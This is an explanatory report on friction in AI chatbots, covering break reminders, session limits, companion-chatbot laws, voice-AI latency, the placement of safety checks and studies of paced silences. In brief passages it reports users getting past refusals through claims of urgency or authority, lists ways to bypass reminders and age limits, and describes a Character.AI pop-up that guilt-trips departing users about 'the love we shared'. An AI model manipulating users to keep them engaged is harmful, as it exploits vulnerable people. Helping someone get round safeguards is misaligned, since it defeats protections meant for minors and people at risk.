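### Questions, misunderstandings and refusals

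A chatbot can also slow a conversation by asking a question or stating its assumptions. *Better Slow than Sorry* tested this in simulated travel and restaurant booking and in simulated household tasks, with another AI model playing the user.

| What the assistant added | Bookings completed correctly | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Stated assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
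| Questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
| Extra detail | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

Combining all three worked best for bookings but was worse than using none of them for household tasks. The researchers suspect that the assistant used up its limited steps talking. Real users might similarly run out of patience, but a simulated user doesn't get annoyed, so the experiment can't show how many questions people would put up with.

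A completed task also isn't necessarily a good outcome. If the woman asks an assistant to send her brother an insult, a clarifying question such as "Do you mean his work address?" makes the insult more likely to arrive.

Chatbots already create a lot of friction by accident. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 249,834 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from April and May 2026. They found friction in 49.7% of the conversations, counting anything that slowed users' progress, including vague requests, misunderstandings and false answers. They called friction productive when it led to clarification, refinement or learning.

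Friction was often productive in complex technical and creative work, such as debugging software or developing a brand. About a third of topics had both frequent friction and a high rate of productive friction, and those topics contained 41% of the tasks with serious consequences. When users responded to friction by challenging the model's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations turned out productively. Rewording the same request was less successful.

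This doesn't mean that adding misunderstandings would help people, since users who challenge a chatbot may know more about the subject and would probably have done well anyway. The conversations were also labeled by an AI model, whose instructions Shao and colleagues had refined on samples of ten conversations until its labels matched their own. This is a weak check because the instructions might fit those samples but work less well on other conversations.

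Refusals are a kind of friction that comes closer to a safeguard. When the chatbot refused a request, some users claimed urgency, appealed to emotion or invoked authority to try to get past the refusal. Users would probably try the same tactics on a pause they could argue with. But before sharing the data, Anthropic removed conversations that broke its usage rules, fewer than 5% of the total. The remaining conversations therefore provide little evidence about how friction affects people who are trying to do harm.

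### None of these studies measured impulsive harm

| Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Use of the chatbot, perceived quality, trust and workload |
| Chen and colleagues | Votes, reactions and whether people continued |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Over-reliance, accuracy and opinions of the system |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Over-reliance, mental load and perceived helpfulness |
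| Chen and Gero | Workload, time, ownership and memory |
| *Pausing for Reflection* | Intentions and trust |
| *Better Slow than Sorry* | Task success with simulated users, and predictions of user satisfaction |
| Shao and colleagues | How conversations went, as labeled by an AI model |

The results on over-reliance are the most relevant to preventing harm, but they concern people accepting wrong answers from an AI. The people choosing ingredients wanted the right answer, and the obstacles helped them notice when the AI was wrong. The woman in the car may understand the assistant's draft and want to send it because it will hurt. Twitter's test of prompts is better evidence about her because it counted the offensive replies people sent.

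Cognitive forcing functions seem more promising when the bad idea comes from the chatbot. Suppose it is about to tell a worried man to move his savings tonight. Asking him to write down his own plan before he sees the advice, or to list the advice's assumptions afterward, might help him spot the error. A delay before the same advice also gives him time to think, but he may just wait and conclude that the chatbot is considering his finances carefully.

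## Do break reminders and session limits protect chatbot users?

Companies and legislators have introduced messages that suggest a break after an hour or more, and limits on when or how long people can chat, but they have mostly not changed how fast chatbots reply. The main concern is companion chatbots, which people use for continuing personal or emotional conversation, whether or not the maker sells them for that purpose. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, cites a Pew survey that found 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

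### What companies do now

Since August 4, 2025, ChatGPT users in long sessions have seen a pop-up that reads, "is this a good time for a break?" The sample in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI didn't announce how often the pop-up would appear, according to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?* Users have to dismiss it to continue, as Windows Report's *ChatGPT Will Now Ask You to Take Breaks in Long Conversations* notes, but that takes only one tap.

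The buttons on ChatGPT's break reminder are an odd choice. Neither plainly offers to end the chat, even though the option to back out was the most effective part of the app one sec. One is labelled "This was helpful", which someone who has just wasted an hour may not want to press.

OpenAI says it cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A break reminder does little to lower that measure, since someone who stops tonight can come back tomorrow. But people who are becoming dependent on a chatbot also come back every day, so OpenAI would need other evidence to tell them apart from satisfied customers.

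Teenagers get more reminders. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) announced in July that reminders for teenagers would become more frequent. A month later, the company introduced a separate version of the chatbot, described in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI turns this version on automatically for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. These users get a reminder if they have been active for 90 minutes within a three-hour window, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* says they may also see reminders that ChatGPT is an AI tool.

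Counting activity within a window works better than timing a single session, because a teenager can't reset the timer by leaving for five minutes. But it still misses a lot of use. Someone who chats from 4:00 to 5:20 and again from 7:30 to 8:50 spends two hours and 40 minutes on ChatGPT without triggering a reminder.

Parents can also set "quiet hours", during which a teenager's account doesn't work. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, this enforced pause requires the parent and teenager to link their accounts and the parent to turn quiet hours on. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent gets a notification if they do. That notification may matter more than the block, because the parent can then ask what is going on.

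Character.AI, where people chat with AI characters, introduced a reminder for all users after an hour, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*. It gave under-18s less freedom to change the setting, according to Inquirer. It also displays a notice that begins "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person", according to ConductAtlas. In October 2025, after several lawsuits, the company limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day. It said the limit would shrink until November 25, when their open-ended chats would end, Fortune (2025) reported. Teenagers could still use the platform to make videos and stories, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

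| Measure | What triggers it | How a user can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT break reminder | A long session | Tap "Keep chatting" |
| ChatGPT break reminder for teens | 90 minutes of activity within three hours | Carry on, since it only encourages a break |
| ChatGPT quiet hours | A schedule set by a parent | Unlink the accounts, which alerts the parent |
| Character.AI reminder | An hour on the platform | Carry on |
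| Character.AI daily limit for minors (2025) | Two hours of chat, then less | Pass as an adult |
| Character.AI ban on open-ended chat for minors | Being under 18 | Pass as an adult |

The ban is the strictest of these measures, but a 16-year-old who can no longer talk to a favorite character may switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards rather than stop using chatbots. Character.AI can't tell from its own records which happened.

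Character.AI has also used friction to keep people from leaving. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* reports that users who try to delete their account see a pop-up warning that they will lose "the love we shared". Like a break reminder, the pop-up interrupts a decision and prompts the user to reconsider. For someone who has finally decided to quit, its harm could outweigh the benefit of an hourly reminder.

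### What the law requires

A law can require companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human, to suggest a break, or to end the session. Only ending the session enforces a pause, because the other two let users decide whether to continue.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to show a notice at least every three hours during a continuing interaction if they know the user is a minor. The notice must remind the minor to take a break and state that the chatbot isn't human. For everyone else, companies must disclose that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to LexBlog.

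New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires companies to tell every user of an AI companion, including adults, that they aren't communicating with a human. The notice can be spoken or written, and it doesn't have to suggest a break. Companies must give it at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, though the opening notice isn't required more than once a day. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the starting date as November 5, 2025.

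| Rule | Say that it isn't human | Suggest a break | End the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1702 | All users, at the start and every three hours | No | No |
| California SB 243, minors | At least every three hours | At least every three hours | No |
| California SB 243, other users | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | No | No |

California nearly chose New York's approach. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier draft of the state's law would have required chatbots to tell all users, at the start and every three hours, that they were not talking to a human. The draft would also have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law contains neither requirement.

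The California law has some gaps. It doesn't define a "continuing" interaction, so a company might restart the timer whenever someone puts down their phone for ten minutes. It also requires the notice only "by default", which seems to allow a setting that turns it off. It exempts a stand-alone voice assistant that neither sustains a relationship with the user nor tends to provoke an emotional response.

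Nine more states have passed laws on companion chatbots that take effect in 2027: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. Hawaii's is already in force. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares these ten laws with those of New York and California. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some require disclosure only at the start, while others require repeated notices. Most also make companies protect minors from features that maximize engagement or encourage emotional dependence, and many require tools that let parents manage screen time. Tobey and colleagues don't list a duty to end long sessions among the common requirements.

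New York has since passed a law targeting chatbot features that make children want to keep talking. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). These include flattery, encouraging secrecy, and suggesting that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $25,000, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026). LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies will also have to verify users' ages.

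The original New York State Senate bill, *S. 9051* (2026), contained no timed reminder or session limit and left the three-hour notice in place. It would have barred chatbots from calling themselves "I" with minors and from using personal information a minor had shared more than twelve hours earlier. A chatbot that cannot use what a child told it the day before is a less convincing friend, so such a rule could weaken attachment without interrupting conversations.

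This approach is promising because it works throughout the conversation rather than once every three hours, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator can easily check whether a notice appeared, but has to argue about whether a reply was flattery or ordinary politeness. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined.

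Some critics want parents, not legislators, to decide how long children chat. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) advises against legal time limits but supports limits that parents can set. A federal bill that senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026 would give parents such controls. Families differ, and two hours of chemistry help is very different from two hours with a simulated boyfriend. But controls that parents have to find and switch on will do little for a child whose parents don't know there is a problem.

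### Do the reminders change anything?

There is little evidence that break reminders and session limits protect chatbot users, despite the amount of proposed legislation. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, while JCOTS warns legislators that they may be acting with "untested policy solutions". JCOTS still recommends new legislation because some of the harms are extreme and companies' voluntary commitments did little to prevent harm on social media. That is reasonable, but it makes measuring the results more important.

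OpenAI could easily measure the effects of its break reminders by showing them at different times to randomly chosen users and comparing how long those users stay, how soon they return and how they feel a month later. It announced the reminders in August 2025 and more frequent ones for teenagers in July 2026, but did not report in either announcement how many people stop when they see one.

Reminders in other products have a mixed record. Hardly any online gamblers stopped when a pop-up interrupted them, while Danish teenagers often stopped at a time limit they had just set. ChatGPT's reminder looks more like the gambling pop-up, because OpenAI decides when it appears. But many chatbot users will be easier to interrupt than gamblers, because someone who has finished planning a holiday, for example, has little reason to stay.

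Session limits are harder to ignore than break reminders, and existing ones keep people away for much longer than Norway's 15-minute gambling breaks did. A chatbot that is unavailable from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. could at least help a teenager sleep, if they don't stay up using another app.

A break may also be too weak a remedy for people who depend on a chatbot. Karen Shen, Dongwook Yoon and colleagues at the University of British Columbia analyzed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. Some felt anxious when they tried to quit, and others reported damage to their work, studies or relationships. For one person, even deleting the app, a much larger obstacle than a pop-up, wasn't enough: "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it."

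According to UBC, the posts fell into three main patterns: role-playing in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment, and endless rounds of questions and answers. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human seems irrelevant to someone who can't stop looking things up, though a break might help them. Some people cut down by turning to writing, drawing, games or other hobbies. Among those who had become attached to a chatbot, building relationships with people helped the most. A reminder that suggests calling a particular friend might therefore work better than one that only mentions a break.

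The posts can't show how common these problems are, because people who feel fine about their chatbot have no reason to post about addiction. They also can't show that long sessions cause distress. Some people may chat longer because they are already lonely, in which case shorter sessions would give them less company without solving the problem. JCOTS likewise found growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence that it causes that harm in the population as a whole.

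The new laws could help answer the question, although they aren't designed to. Nine states' laws start in 2027, which would suit a difference-in-differences study if companies vary their reminders by state. A company that shows the same reminder nationwide provides no comparison group. From July 2027, California will collect counts of each company's referrals to crisis services, but SB 243 doesn't require any figures on break reminders. A separate California law from September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children and undergo independent audits. Auditors would learn more from the share of minors who stop after a reminder than from checking only that the reminder appeared.

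### Can it hurt to hear that a chatbot isn't human?

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo object to mandatory reminders that chatbots aren't human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes their argument.

People in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so reminding users that a chatbot isn't human might even strengthen their attachment.

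Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders that a chatbot isn't human cause pain. Some people take comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it isn't a person. Telling an isolated person that their only source of support isn't human may make them feel more alone. They fear that, in the most extreme case, someone might think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot. They point to the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed a wish to join a chatbot.

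Parts of this argument conflict. If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new information, and it is unclear why it would make them confide more. The claim that reminders cause pain is more plausible, because being reminded of something you know can still hurt. For example, an app that told a widow every three hours that her husband was dead could upset her, even though she already knew. But if drawing attention to a known fact can cause pain, it might also weaken an attachment, so users' knowledge that the chatbot isn't human is not enough to determine how reminders affect them.

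The evidence also comes mostly from studies of how people relate to chatbots, not from tests of reminders. One final message shows that someone can wish to join a chatbot, but not that a reminder would cause or intensify that wish. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts and less harmful in less emotional conversations, and call for research on when to send them.

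The case for reminders is strongest for people who are confused about what they are talking to. Shen says chatbots are so convincing that some users don't know they aren't real, and her team suggests that reminders within the chat could help. This conflicts with the claim that users already know, but the two teams may be describing different people. Someone who picks a companion from a menu and names it knows it is software, while someone whose chatbot has spent weeks saying it loves them may have become less sure.

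California's rule for adults is a poor fit for a person in a delusion. It applies when a reasonable person would be misled, and someone in a delusion may be misled by a chatbot that would fool hardly anyone else. New York's notice reaches that person, but it also reaches isolated users who already know the chatbot isn't human and find that painful. Washington's law goes further than most by requiring companies to prevent chatbots from expressly claiming to any user that they are human. That seems a better compromise, since it protects people from a false answer without repeatedly reminding them of an unwelcome truth.

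The objection to reminding users that a chatbot isn't human doesn't by itself count against break reminders. ChatGPT's break pop-up doesn't mention what ChatGPT is, and people can take a break without thinking about whether their companion has feelings. But California requires its notice for minors to include both messages, so a lonely 15-year-old can't get the break suggestion without the reminder that the chatbot isn't human. New York requires that reminder but not a break suggestion.

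### A crisis in the fifth minute

Timed break reminders depend on how long someone has been chatting, which is a poor indicator of how they are feeling. Someone who opens a chatbot because they have just lost their job may be in despair by the fifth minute, but under a three-hour rule the first reminder would arrive 175 minutes later.

A hypothetical example shows how rarely a timed reminder would come soon enough to help in a crisis. Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 90 last 20 minutes, nine last two hours and one lasts five hours, for a total of 3,180 minutes. If a crisis is equally likely to begin in any of those minutes, we can calculate how often a reminder would arrive within ten minutes of its start.

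With a reminder every three hours, only the five-hour conversation gets one, so only ten of the minutes qualify:

10 ÷ 3,180 ≈ 0.3%

With a reminder every 90 minutes, the two-hour conversations get one each and the five-hour conversation gets three:

(9 × 10 + 3 × 10) ÷ 3,180 ≈ 3.8%

Long conversations are probably riskier per minute, which strengthens the case for timed reminders. But even if each minute of the five-hour conversation were ten times as risky, the three-hour reminder would come in time for only about 1.7% of crises. A reminder every ten minutes would reach almost everyone, but people would soon stop noticing it.

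Asking "Is this a good time for a break?" makes sense when someone has lost track of the evening, but someone who has just written that they can't go on needs a response to what they wrote. For this reason, all twelve state laws also require a crisis procedure that doesn't depend on a timer. OpenAI similarly introduced its break reminders alongside changes meant to help ChatGPT recognize distress and guide people toward professional care.

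An enforced limit could also keep a parent from learning that a teenager is in danger. If their accounts are linked, OpenAI's reviewers may alert the parent when the teenager's messages show signs of serious self-harm risk. The teenager can't send those messages during quiet hours, so they can't trigger an alert. Blocking ChatGPT at 2 a.m. may prevent a conversation that would have made things worse, but it may also prevent one that would have led to an alert.

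## What does a pause do in a spoken conversation with an AI?

Someone waiting for a text reply can watch a pulsing cursor, but a pause on a voice call is just silence, and people attach a lot of meaning to silence. They are used to very quick replies. In 2009 Stivers and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in videos of everyday conversation in ten languages. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer estimate from 24 languages, with an average of 59 milliseconds. Nobody can plan an answer that fast, so listeners must start before the speaker stops.

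A longer gap therefore carries meaning. Stivers and colleagues found that people confirm something faster than they deny it. *Whose turn is it anyway* explains that when an answer is due and doesn't come, people may treat the silence as a refusal or a sign of an unwelcome answer. A man who asks his sister for a loan and hears nothing for a second can probably guess that she will say no. If they are on the phone, he may also wonder whether the line has gone dead.

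Cultures differ in how long a silence must last before it means something. In recorded conversations among speakers of Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, about half of the silences lasted more than 0.9 seconds, according to *Expanded transition spaces*. Some users may therefore hear doubt in a one-second pause that others find ordinary.

### How a voice AI produces a reply

Many voice AIs use a chain of separate models:

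1. A detector decides that the person has finished speaking, usually after a certain amount of silence.
2. A speech recognizer turns the person's words into text.
3. A language model starts writing a reply.
4. A speech synthesizer turns the first words of the reply into sound.
5. The sound travels to the person's device and starts playing.

The first step is hard because people also pause in the middle of a sentence. A system that responds too soon interrupts them, but waiting too long makes it seem slow. OpenAI offers developers a detector that waits longer if the speaker trails off with "uhhm", but it has higher latency.

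Braun (2026), in *Voice-Light*, timed the stages of a spoken AI system's reply. The median times were 502 milliseconds to detect that the person had finished, 336 for the language model's first word, 444 for the first sound and 95 to reach the browser. These add up to 1,377 milliseconds, but the median wait was 836 because the stages overlap. The system can start drafting a reply after about 160 milliseconds of silence, before it has established whether the person has finished. It holds the draft back and discards it if the person says more. Only one person tested the system, and the stage times come from 13 replies, so the figures are mainly illustrative.

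Other systems use a single model that takes in speech without waiting for a transcript. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) compared a model of this type with a chain on the same hardware. The single model produced its first token within about 40 milliseconds in 90% of cases, while the chain needed about 800. But the gap can be much smaller by the time users hear a sound. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) measured about 702 milliseconds to the first sound for a single speech model and 755 for a chain.

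A full-duplex speech system listens while it speaks. Some of these systems are single models, such as Moshi and the one in *DuplexSLA* (2026), and others are chains of separate components, such as those in *Voice-Light* and *HiThink Turn* (2026). In *TASTE2* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues timed three commercial apps on phones in March 2026.

| System | Design | Delay before the reply | How researchers measured it |
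|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Single full-duplex model | 0.27 seconds | Benchmark |
| *DuplexSLA* | Single full-duplex model | About 0.30 seconds | The developers' own tests |
| *HiThink Turn* | Full-duplex chain | 0.63 seconds | Benchmark |
| *Voice-Light* | Full-duplex chain | 0.84 seconds | One user's browser |
| ChatGPT Voice | Commercial app | 1.37 seconds | Five tries on a phone |
| Grok | Commercial app | 2.31 seconds | Five tries on a phone |
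| Gemini Live | Commercial app | 4.03 seconds | Five tries on a phone |

The research systems look faster partly because the benchmark leaves out delays in the app and its connection. Gemini Live took 1.3 seconds on the same benchmark as Moshi. The apps have probably also changed since March.

Some of the fastest results come from systems that interrupt. On that benchmark, Moshi started talking in 98% of cases where the user had only paused, compared with 26% to 31% for Gemini Live. *Context Spanning* (2026) lists delays as short as 0.064 seconds, but *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that the benchmark counts the delay as zero when a reply starts before the speaker has finished. A very low average may therefore partly reflect interruptions.

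These delays also make it hard for a short silent pause to prompt reflection. ChatGPT Voice took more than six times as long to answer as people typically do. If a designer adds two seconds of silence to let the user reconsider, the user can't tell the pause from a slow connection.

### Where a safety check fits

A safety check can also add to the wait. Hippocratic AI, a company whose voice agents phone patients, aims for a reply in less than about a second. In Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, its researchers write the delay as a sum:

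time to first sound = detecting the end of speech + finishing the transcript + first words from the language model + first sound from the synthesizer + playback

They allow 150 to 300 milliseconds for the first two terms together, about 500 for the language model, and 100 to 200 for the synthesizer. That leaves 0 to 250 milliseconds for everything else, including playback and safety.

The midpoints of those ranges add up to 225 + 500 + 150 = 875 milliseconds before playback. Suppose a safety check takes 100 milliseconds and the language model writes 50 tokens a second. A 20-token first sentence then takes 400 milliseconds to write, and the full 150-token reply takes three seconds.

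| What the system checks | Added delay | Time to first sound |
|---|---|---|
| The user's words, before the model starts | 100 ms | 975 ms |
| The user's words, while the model gets started | 0 ms | 875 ms |
| The first sentence of the reply, before speaking it | 500 ms | 1,375 ms |
| The full reply, before speaking it | 3,100 ms | 3,975 ms |
| The reply, while the user hears it | 0 ms | 875 ms |

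Developers already use several of these designs. LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes a tool that checks the transcript of each spoken turn before the model may answer. The system in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) checks the user's prompt while sending it to the model, and then checks each token of the reply. In the table, checking while the model runs appears to add no delay, but it depends on having the transcript in time. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* warns that the transcript of a user's latest words can arrive after the model starts its reply.

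The transcript may also leave out a person's tone or a background sound that changes the meaning of a sentence, so *AudioGuard* (2026) combines checks on the sound with checks on the words.

Checking the full reply before speaking would add three seconds of silence, which is too much for ordinary conversation. Checking sentence by sentence adds much less delay because speech is slow. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word sentence takes six seconds to say. The system can write and check the next sentence in about half a second, so the user waits only for the first one. A short opening sentence would reduce that wait.

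Checks on single tokens are faster still, and *Kelp* (2025) describes one that adds less than half a millisecond. But *SentGuard* (2026) argues that judging fragments of a sentence leads to unstable decisions, and checks whole sentences instead. That makes particular sense for speech, where "You could move your savings tonight" sounds like bad advice until the speaker adds "but you would probably regret it."

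The alternative is to start speaking and cut the reply off if a check fails. In OpenAI's toolkit for voice agents, safety checks run on the transcript of the agent's reply while the system is returning it, and can block the rest. This adds no delay, but the user may already have heard the harmful part. If the system takes two seconds to react, the user hears five words at a speaking rate of 150 words a minute. A chat window can delete a sentence or replace it with a warning, but a voice agent can't remove what it has already said. A false alarm can also do harm if it cuts the reply off after the advice about moving the savings but before the warning that follows.

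A small buffer is a compromise. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes holding text back briefly before displaying it, so that the model can keep writing while the check catches up. The same method should work for speech. If something harmful still gets through, the system needs an exact record of what the user heard to correct it. *Voice-Light* and the voice system in *TASTE2* both keep this record and leave unplayed words out of the conversation history.

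For the woman in the car, the system could delay the action without slowing the conversation. OpenAI's developer guide describes pausing before steps such as cancellations and edits until a person approves them. An assistant could similarly hold the message to her brother until she approves it, while it keeps talking to her.

A spoken confirmation needs accurate speech recognition. If the assistant asks "Send it?" and hears "no" as "now", it sends the message the user wanted to stop. Hippocratic AI uses a second check on one-word answers, which takes 100 milliseconds. Mukherjee and colleagues report that it cut errors on such answers from 2.4% to 0.2%. The company tested its own product, but a gain anywhere near that size would justify the delay.

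### What happened when a chatbot chose its silences

The most detailed recent study of deliberate silence in AI conversation used text. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed ten videos of counseling sessions and identified 289 moments that showed how counselors time their replies. Counselors answered immediately 29% of the time, usually because the client wanted information. They paused for a few seconds when a client was vague or stuck in a negative belief, and occasionally waited as long as 16 seconds when a client was in great distress.

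The researchers then built a chatbot that classified each message and chose a silence to match. They randomly assigned 25 people to this chatbot and 25 to one that replied as soon as it could. Both chatbots used GPT-4o. Participants imagined themselves in two situations, one about a career and one about a relationship, and talked to their chatbot about each for at least ten minutes.

In the career conversations, people rated the paced chatbot higher than the other one for listening (5.74 out of 7, against 5.05) and emotional trust (5.45 against 4.73). Neither difference was significant in the relationship conversations. In both kinds of conversation, people found the paced chatbot more humanlike and the conversation smoother. They didn't have more confidence in its competence.

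It is hard to say how much of this came from the silences, because the paced chatbot also had different instructions, such as to restate the user's words or suggest a slow breath. Its screen showed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly", while the other chatbot's screen showed only "Thinking..." or "Answering...". Jiang and colleagues used software to compare the content of the replies and found no significant difference between the groups. But such software detects a change of subject better than a warmer phrase, so the wording could still explain some of the result.

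People also used more emotional words and said "I" and "me" more often with the paced chatbot, which the researchers interpret as deeper self-disclosure. But they counted the total number of such words, and the paced conversations had more turns, so the totals would rise even if each message were no more personal. Messages averaged 19.9 words with the paced chatbot and 18.2 with the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

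Some participants disliked the silences. One wondered whether the system was malfunctioning, and another said a slow AI "didn't even put in the effort". All the participants were under 35 and from East Asian cultural backgrounds, where silence can be a sign of respect, so people from other backgrounds might be less patient.

The study doesn't show that silence would work on a voice call. Jiang and colleagues argue that a three-second silence there is more likely to seem awkward or like a connection error. They sensibly suggest using a filler such as "Well..." with a change in tone and a short pause instead, but they didn't test this.

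### Silence, an announced pause, or company

Suppose the woman in the car tells the assistant to send her message, and the designer wants the assistant to wait ten seconds before sending it. The assistant could fill those seconds in three ways.

If the AI paused by saying nothing, the user would probably assume that it hadn't heard her and repeat the command, perhaps more angrily. She wouldn't know that the pause was a chance to change her mind.

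The assistant could announce the pause by saying, "I'll send that in ten seconds. Say stop to cancel." The user then knows that the system is working and how long she has, and she has an easy way to back out, as in the app one sec. But she can also talk over the announcement, so the designer has to decide what happens if she says "just send it". In *Voice-Light*, the reply fades when the user starts speaking and pauses within half a second. If she keeps talking for 900 milliseconds, the system gives up its turn. Yielding like this is polite, but it makes a spoken pause easy to break unless the message stays on hold regardless of what she says.

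Or it could keep her company by speaking more slowly, making small sounds such as "mm-hm" or asking a question. This avoids silence and could fill a pause much longer than ten seconds. But a question like "What did he say about the money?" may encourage her to go over her grievance again, which made people angrier in Bushman's experiment. Asking whether she wants to ring a friend may be safer.

Some evidence suggests that fillers and listening sounds improve how people experience a voice agent. Jiang and colleagues cite studies including Cho and colleagues' 2022 study of Amazon's Alexa as evidence that sounds such as "hmm" and "yeah" make users feel heard. They also cite experiments by Jeong and colleagues (2019) and Boukaram and colleagues (2021) on using conversational fillers to cover slow replies. These studies support announcing a pause or filling it with such sounds rather than leaving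 the user in silence. However, they were about making conversations more pleasant, so they don't show whether an angry person would cancel a message.

A pause can also backfire if the answer that follows is poor, perhaps because people expect a better answer after a wait. In a study by Park and colleagues that Jiang and colleagues describe, slower replies increased people's trust in an algorithm when its advice was accurate and reduced it when the advice was inaccurate.

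Slower speech has less evidence behind it. Hippocratic AI says its agent speaks in a gentler rhythm when a patient sounds overwhelmed, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't compare patients who heard the slower speech with those who didn't. Some systems may not be able to slow down reliably. When researchers asked two versions of the *TASTE2* model to speak slowly, human raters gave the results average scores of 3.0 and 3.8 out of 5. Neither version could whisper on request, though each had only one try.

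### A user in crisis

Jiang and colleagues warn that someone with acute anxiety could take a long silence for abandonment. This is an inference, since their chatbot used its strategy for severe distress only eight times in 426 turns, and the participants were acting out a situation they had read about.

The concern is still reasonable. In the counseling videos, the client could see the counselor nod or lean forward during a silence. One participant in the experiment said that silence is easier to interpret when you can see the other person's face or hear their tone. A status message could help in a text chat, but a person lying in the dark with a phone to their ear won't see it. Even the chatbot in the experiment introduced its longest silences by saying, "Let's just take a deep breath here", and guiding the user's breathing.

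A voice AI can also fail a distressed person by answering too soon. People who are crying or trying to say something painful may stop for several seconds mid-thought. Braun tested a simple timing rule that waits at most 800 milliseconds, and it wrongly interrupted only one of 37 pauses. But those pauses came from ordinary conversations, and the rule would interrupt anyone who paused for longer. Waiting for someone to finish is different from leaving them without an answer, even though the person hears silence in both cases.

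Mukherjee and colleagues describe latency as a safety constraint in clinical phone calls because the silence it causes can reduce patients' trust and hide signs of illness. Their data from millions of calls puts them in a good position to notice this, but they don't report an experiment that varied the length of the silence.

### Emergencies

If a man shouts that his wife has stopped breathing and tells his phone to call an ambulance, the phone shouldn't ask "Are you sure?" We don't need an experiment to know that every second of delay is harmful. It is harder to recognize an emergency when the user doesn't say it is one.

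Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026) tested whether voice models speak up about danger without being asked, in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and changed one passage in each. In one version the speaker was about to do something dangerous, and in another the passage was neutral. The researchers counted how often a model started talking within four seconds.

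Moshi and PersonaPlex, a related model, were only slightly more likely to speak up after dangerous passages than after neutral ones (10% versus 7% for Moshi, 16% versus 10% for PersonaPlex). Telling the models in advance to interrupt if the speaker mentioned doing something unsafe didn't help. In a separate test, the speaker stopped for ten seconds after the dangerous passage. PersonaPlex then replied every time and Moshi about half the time, but only 7% of PersonaPlex's replies and 4% of Moshi's contained a warning.

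To interrupt someone who is talking themselves into a threat, a voice AI has to detect the problem and speak before the person has finished. The models Peng and colleagues tested mostly failed to do this even for physical danger. A silent pause wouldn't help either, because the models rarely gave a warning even when they had ten seconds of silence. The commercial apps in the table above weren't part of the experiment and may do better. Another AI model judged the replies, so the percentages are approximate, but they are too low for a few mistakes to change the conclusion.

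### People who depend on voice

Some people use voice because a disability makes a screen or keyboard hard or impossible to use. None of the experiments described here tested pauses with these users, so what follows is inference.

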